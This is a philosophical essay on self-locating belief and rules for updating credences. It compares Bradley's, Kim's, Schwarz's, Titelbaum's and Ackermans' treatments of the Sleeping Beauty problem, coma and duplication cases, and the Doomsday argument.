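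In *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, Bradley (2011) argues that in an important range of cases, acquiring a belief about the time should have no effect on eternal beliefs. Bradley defends this claim against two supposed counterexamples, the Prisoner and Sleeping Beauty. Bradley's 2007 dissertation, *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, gives a fuller version of the argument.

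According to the dissertation, the prisoner learns an eternal fact that is easy to overlook. Suppose he measures time by an inner sense, in units whose real length he does not know, and eight have passed. He now knows that the light was on after eight of these units. He could not have been sure of that at 6 p.m., because if he was going to stay in prison, the light might have gone off before eight units had passed.

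Spohn's figures fit this account. Suppose that at 6 p.m. the prisoner already expected to be as unsure of the time at the eighth unit as he now is, with a credence of 2/3 that midnight had not yet come. The light is certain to be on at that point if he will go free, and has a probability of 2/3 of being on if he will stay. Ordinary conditionalization then gives his credence in release as

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 3/5.

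The number is the same, and Preservation has no exception. Spohn also agrees with Bradley that the passage of time alone does not change the prisoner's credence, which stays at 1/2 until the prisoner takes account of the light.

The same defence does not show that Beauty gains new evidence. The prisoner remembers the evening, so he has some sense of how long it has lasted, but both of Beauty's possible wakings feel the same. She was certain on Sunday that at least one such waking would occur, so Bradley concludes that her credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

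The dissertation also answers thirders such as Weintraub, who hold that waking gives Beauty new evidence. Bradley grants that being awake would favor tails if Beauty's subconscious could pick one of the two days at random and check whether she was awake. Her credence in heads would then be 1/3. But she can observe only days on which she is awake, and there is sure to be at least one, so finding herself awake is no evidence about the coin. The same point is a serious objection to Spohn's later argument for 1/3, which treats "I am awake now" as evidence that rules out the possibility that the coin landed heads and today is Tuesday. It doesn't affect Kim's argument, because Kim never gives Beauty a credence in that possibility.

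Bradley's general thesis covers only beliefs about one's position that one was never uncertain about. Its model case is a rollercoaster passenger who sees the top of the loop ahead and knows she will reach it. When she arrives, she gains the belief "I am at the top now", which should not affect her other opinions. But when Beauty is unsure of the day and then hears that it is Monday, Bradley, like Lewis, has her conditionalize, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3.

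Beauty's waking fits the rollercoaster example less well. She knew she would wake, but once awake she can't tell which waking it is, whereas the passenger always knows where she is. Bradley acknowledges that all the problem cases involve some imprecision of this kind. Kim's rule gives Bradley's answer for the passenger, because only one elapsed time is possible and she was certain in advance of what she would see. It gives a different answer for Beauty, because two elapsed times are possible and on Sunday she was not certain that she would be awake after the longer one.

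## Rival rules and the reach of Kim's rule

Kim's rule relies on Beauty's opinion, when she wakes, about how long ago Sunday was. Some of Kim's rivals think Beauty's Sunday beliefs already determine how far she should shift them. Others think her Sunday beliefs don't constrain what she should believe now.

### Pulling and pushing

In the 2016 blog post *Belief update*, Schwarz sorts shifting rules into two groups. Under a "pulling" rule, a person estimates how much time has passed, perhaps from an inner sense of time, moves her old beliefs forward by that amount, and then conditionalizes on her new evidence. Under a "pushing" rule, she moves each possibility she believed in forward to the next moment at which relevant information would reach her, and then conditionalizes. That moment may be an hour away in one possibility and a year away in another. She doesn't first estimate how much time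 has passed, and she treats a feeling that it has been a long time as evidence, like something she sees or hears.

Schwarz uses the example of a coma patient to argue that pulling rules give wrong answers. The patient is 90% confident that his doctors will wake him after a week and 10% confident that they will wake him after a day. He also knows that, whenever he wakes, it will seem that only a day or two has passed. When he wakes, he should ignore that feeling and remain 90% confident that he slept for a week.

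Suppose instead that he follows a pulling rule, and that his sense of time gives a 90% probability that one day has passed, 5% that two have and 1% that seven have. The two-day possibility is ruled out because the doctors would not wake him then in either case. The remaining possibilities work out as follows.

| Length of coma | Earlier credence | Weight from his sense of time | Product | Rescaled |
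|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| One day | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

He is now about 91% confident that he slept for a day, because of a feeling he knew he would have either way.

Schwarz's post does not mention Kim. Kim's formula looks like a pulling rule, since its weights are the later self's credences about elapsed time, but it handles the patient's case differently. The patient's earlier credence in a week's coma was 1 given that he wakes after seven days, and 0 given that he wakes after one. His new credence in a week's coma therefore equals the weight he now gives to seven days. If that weight is 0.9, he gets the right answer. If he takes the weights straight from his sense of time, his credence in a week's coma falls to about 1%, which is worse than under the pulling rule, because the calculation no longer uses his earlier opinion about the coma's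 length.

Kim's rule therefore survives the example, but only because it does not specify where the weights should come from. One could set them by weighting each elapsed time in proportion to one's earlier credence that one would wake after that time with one's present evidence. For the patient, this gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On Sunday, Beauty's credence was 1 that she would wake on Monday with memories stopping at Sunday, and 1/2 that she would do so on Tuesday. These credences rescale to weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so her credence in heads is 1/3. A halfer would reject this method because it counts the tails world twice, once for each waking.

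Schwarz also objects to treating one's earlier self as an expert, as Kim's defence of the rule does. A person who consults an outside expert, like the friend further along the path, may think she is standing in a place the expert is confident is empty, in which case she can't fully defer. Schwarz thinks this explains the appeal of pulling rules, but that the analogy is mistaken. A person's previous credences are the state from which her present beliefs develop, and an updating rule specifies how they should develop. She doesn't come across those credences and have to work out how they relate to her.

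This objection concerns the weights and does not touch the carry-over premise.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality*, says that he and Meacham arrived at the same replacement for conditionalization, which Meacham published in 2010 and Schwarz in 2012. It is a pushing rule:

C_new(A) = C_old(A will hold at the next moment | E will hold at the next moment)

On Sunday night, Beauty is certain that she will next receive relevant information when she wakes on Monday. Nothing she expects to notice then bears on the coin toss, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. But the rule also makes her certain that it is Monday.

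Kim's rule and the pushing rule agree about heads given Monday, so they differ only over whether Beauty should give Tuesday some credence. Most people think she obviously should. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum, commenting on an earlier post by Schwarz, called it "crazy" to demand that people who can't track the time be certain of it. If "next" meant "in five minutes", someone who entered a sensory deprivation tank at noon would have to be certain at 12:05 that it was 12:05.

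### Titelbaum's rule

Titelbaum's own rule, as Schwarz presents it, avoids the word "now". The person looks for a description that she is certain fits only the present moment, and whose meaning does not depend on when she uses it. Her new credence in A is then her old credence that A would hold at the moment described, given that her present evidence would hold at that moment. For example, someone who dozes off in a talk at 2:30 and wakes to see that it is 2:50 can use "2:50". If the talk is still going, her credence that it will overrun should equal her 2:30 credence that it would overrun, conditional on its not having finished by 2:50.

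Beauty has no clock, and in the usual story her two possible wakings feel the same, so no description will do. Titelbaum's rule needs some difference between them. Suppose she knows that a dog will bark on exactly one of the two mornings, equally likely to be either. She wakes and hears it, so she can describe the present as "the morning when I wake to barking". If the coin lands tails, she is sure to have such a morning. If it lands heads, the probability is 1/2, because she may sleep through the barking. Her credence in heads is therefore

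(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

She gets the same answer if she wakes to silence.

Schwarz objects that a rule of this kind reaches too far into the future. The theory that each of us will have every humanly possible experience exactly once guarantees that today's experience occurs at some time. Its rivals do not, so under Titelbaum's rule today's experience confirms the theory. Tomorrow's experience would confirm it too, and a person following the rule would grow steadily more confident in this absurd theory just by having experiences. A pushing rule avoids this because it depends only on what was likely to come next.

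Kim (2015), in *Titelbaum’s Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty*, raises another objection to the theory. In the first version, which is Lewis's, the experimenters tell Beauty on Monday that it is Monday. Titelbaum's theory puts her credence in heads at 1/2 once she knows this. Learning the day raised her credence, so it must have been lower when she woke. The second version adds a waking on Wednesday, when she knows what day it is. Between Sunday and Wednesday she learns no eternal claim that bears on the coin, so her credence on Wednesday should be 1/2. If we describe her beliefs using only eternal claims, the theory also makes her Monday credence equal to her Wednesday credence, so she should have woken on Monday with a credence of 1/2, the halfer's answer. Kim argues that such a small change in the story can't justify the different answer.

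Titelbaum replies that the second comparison leaves out "it is Monday", a claim Beauty is unsure of when she wakes. Once we add it, the equality no longer follows, and he argues that we should not trust a result that disappears when we describe the person's beliefs more fully. Kim had anticipated this objection, arguing that if a model had to include every claim the person has an opinion about, it would have to include "it is now 8 a.m. on Monday". The theory would then yield nothing even for someone who wakes knowing the day but not the hour. Titelbaum does not accept so broad a requirement, so he and Kim still disagree about which claims a model may omit.

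Kim's own rule avoids this problem, because an extra waking on Wednesday changes none of its inputs.

### What accuracy recommends

The pushing rule works well for people who keep their memories, but Beauty can't keep hers if the coin lands tails. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) asks how she should update given this limitation. He judges an update by its expected accuracy, meaning how close to the truth she should expect it to bring her, given her credences beforehand. He requires a measure of accuracy on which anyone with coherent credences expects their own to be the most accurate.

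If only Monday's accuracy counts, the best update leaves Beauty with credence 1/2 in heads and certain that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this "steadfast halfing". But if the coin lands tails, she will wake on Tuesday in the same state, equally certain that it is Monday. Suppose she knew in advance that the coin had landed tails, and her beliefs about the day were scored by squared distance from the truth, where lower is better. Certainty that it is Monday scores 0 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, for a total of 2. Dividing her credence evenly between the two days scores 1/2 on each, for a total of 1. Schwarz concludes that she should take both wakings into account, even if the coin lands heads, because she can't tell how it landed.

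This leaves open how much the two tails wakings should count together. Schwarz averages their accuracy, so the heads waking on Monday has weight 1/2 and each tails waking has weight 1/4. The best credences equal these weights and match Lewis's figures, including the rise in her credence in heads to 2/3 when she hears that it is Monday. If we add the accuracy of the two tails wakings instead of averaging, all three wakings have equal weight and her credence in heads on waking is 1/3.

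Choosing between averaging and adding amounts to choosing whether to accept the carry-over premise. Adding gives "heads and Monday" the same weight as "tails and Monday", as Kim's rule requires, while averaging gives "heads and Monday" twice the weight of "tails and Monday".

Schwarz's main argument for averaging is a science-fiction case. While Fred sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on a moon. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will build a second Fred on another moon. Adding would raise his credence in tails to 2/3 when he wakes, although he has learned nothing unexpected. It would also make people ever more confident in interpretations of quantum mechanics on which they are constantly splitting. Both results seem wrong, but they do not count against Kim's rule. That rule lowers Beauty's credence in heads because she is unsure how much time has passed.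 Each Fred is sure that only one night has passed, so the formula leaves his credence at 1/2.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, shows that averaging also has odd results. In Schwarz's and Kim's versions of the story, the experimenters erase Beauty's memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails, but in Lewis's version they erase it however the coin lands. So in Lewis's version, if the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes on Wednesday with memories that stop at Sunday, and her Wednesday beliefs also develop directly from her Sunday ones. Heads then has two wakings to average over, which lowers her Monday credence in heads to 1/3. In Elga's version, where the drug also erases a Tuesday waking, it is 3/7. But what she will remember on Wednesday should hardly affect her credence in heads on Monday.

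The problem is clearer in a more extreme case. If the coin lands tails, the experimenters wake Beauty on a million days, but they tell her the date immediately on every day after Tuesday. Her situation on Monday and Tuesday is the same as before, but averaging spreads the tails weight over a million days, so it implies that she should wake on Monday with a credence of about 0.999998 in heads.

Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which gives 1/2 in every version. However, if she also cares about how accurate she will be after hearing that it is Monday, her best credence on waking falls to about 0.42 on the squared-distance measure. This number depends on how heavily she counts her later beliefs, so it is no more a general answer than the others. But it shows that caring about accuracy leads to 1/2 only if one also makes several contestable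 choices.

Ackermans also argues directly for a credence in heads below 1/2. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream each morning before anyone wakes her. She knows she is dreaming but has no evidence about the coin and does not know the day, so she gives some credence to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When the experimenters wake her, she rules that possibility out and her credence in heads falls. This is close to Spohn's argument, but it gives Beauty a state of mind before waking that halfers can't easily deny she has. The argument applies only if the experimenters erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands. In Kim's version, a Beauty dreaming on Tuesday after heads would remember Monday, so the dream cannot support the Lesser view in that version.

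### Whether past beliefs matter at all

Schwarz accepts, for reasons much like Spohn's, that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports heads to degree 1/3, but he denies that she should therefore believe it to that degree. He thinks most thirders are asking what her present evidence supports, while halfers are asking how her earlier beliefs should change.

He lists Kim's 2009 paper among the exceptions, which argue for thirding from rules about how beliefs should change over time. He makes two complaints about this group but doesn't say which applies to whom. The first is that some of the rules base opinions about the world on earlier beliefs, but opinions about the time only on present evidence. The second is that some rules are incomplete, because they allow both thirding and steadfast halfing, and only intuition excludes the latter. Both complaints fit Kim's formula as reconstructed here.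 Although the formula doesn't contain a reply to the first, Kim could point out that memory loss breaks the link between Beauty's last opinion about the day and her present one, while the coin's chance of landing heads on Sunday is still a good guide.

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss reject every rule of this type. They defend versions of "time-slice" rationality, on which only a person's present state of mind bears on what she should now believe. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues against this view with the case of a scientist who builds a copy of her own brain in a vat. On Monday she is rightly confident that she is not a brain in a vat. On Friday she switches the copy on, and it has all her experiences and apparent memories. If the two have the same evidence, and that evidence favors neither location, then time-slice rationality implies that she should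 become unsure which of them she is. Schwarz thinks she should stay confident, because she learns nothing on Friday that she would have counted on Monday as a reason for doubt.

He adds that she would predictably lose money if she gave in to the doubt. In a version where her whole body and surroundings are copied, so that both she and the copy can bet, she might pay 90 cents on Monday for a ticket worth a dollar if she once went to school. Once the copy exists, she would sell the ticket back for 60 cents. She could even comfort herself about a lump in her neck by having someone build a hundred copies of her in which the lump was harmless.

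Time-slice philosophers can reply that these problems come from having poor evidence. Schwarz answers that an agent could avoid them by simply keeping her beliefs. That is persuasive for the scientist, whose memory nobody has touched, but less so for Beauty, who may already have lost her memory of a day. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz doubts that he and Meacham have convinced anyone of their rule, and he thinks this is because most philosophers don't believe in norms for how beliefs should change over time. Those philosophers would not accept Kim's rule either, even though many accept its verdict on Beauty.

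### A million wakings and the Doomsday argument

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists, or from one's position in it. Beauty's case is a small example, and increasing the number of wakings shows what each view implies. Suppose she wakes once if the coin lands heads and on a million days if it lands tails, every waking feels the same, and nobody tells her the date at first. If she gives each possible waking equal credence, Kim's formula gives heads a credence of 1 in 1,000,001.

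| View | Heads on waking | Heads after hearing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's rule with equal credences | 1/1,000,001 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1,000,000/1,000,001 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under Kim's rule, Beauty wakes almost certain of tails, while under Lewis's view she becomes almost certain on Monday that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) rejects both the 1/2 and the 1/3 view and proposes a hybrid, which is a double-halfer view.

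The number in the first row is tiny because the credences are equal, which Kim's rule does not require. But her credence in heads is half her credence that it is Monday, so to keep it at 0.4 she would have to be 80% sure that this was the first of what might be a million identical mornings, and it is hard to see what could justify that.

When Lewis's Beauty hears "Monday" and raises her credence in heads, her reasoning has the same form as the Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that this history will probably be short. Suppose there will ever be either 200 billion humans or 200 trillion, you think these totals equally likely, and you are roughly the 100 billionth human. If you regard yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, your birth rank is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total, so your credence in that total rises to 1,000/1,001.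 Similarly, Beauty starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads, learns that she is at an early waking, and becomes more confident in heads because it is the outcome with fewer wakings.

Kim's rule does not allow this step for Beauty. Her credence in heads falls before she hears that it is Monday, and the news only raises it back to 1/2, whether or not she has equal credences.

It does not follow that the Doomsday argument fails. Kim's rule shifts one person's credences from an earlier time to a later one. Before birth, nobody had credences about the length of human history, so the rule does not apply. Someone could add the principle that one's own existence favors a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people it contains. That would make the larger total a thousand times more probable at the start and cancel the Doomsday shift exactly. But the principle would need its own defence, because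 Kim's reason for lowering Beauty's credence in heads is that on Sunday she knew what she might wake to, and no one is in that position with respect to the whole of human history.
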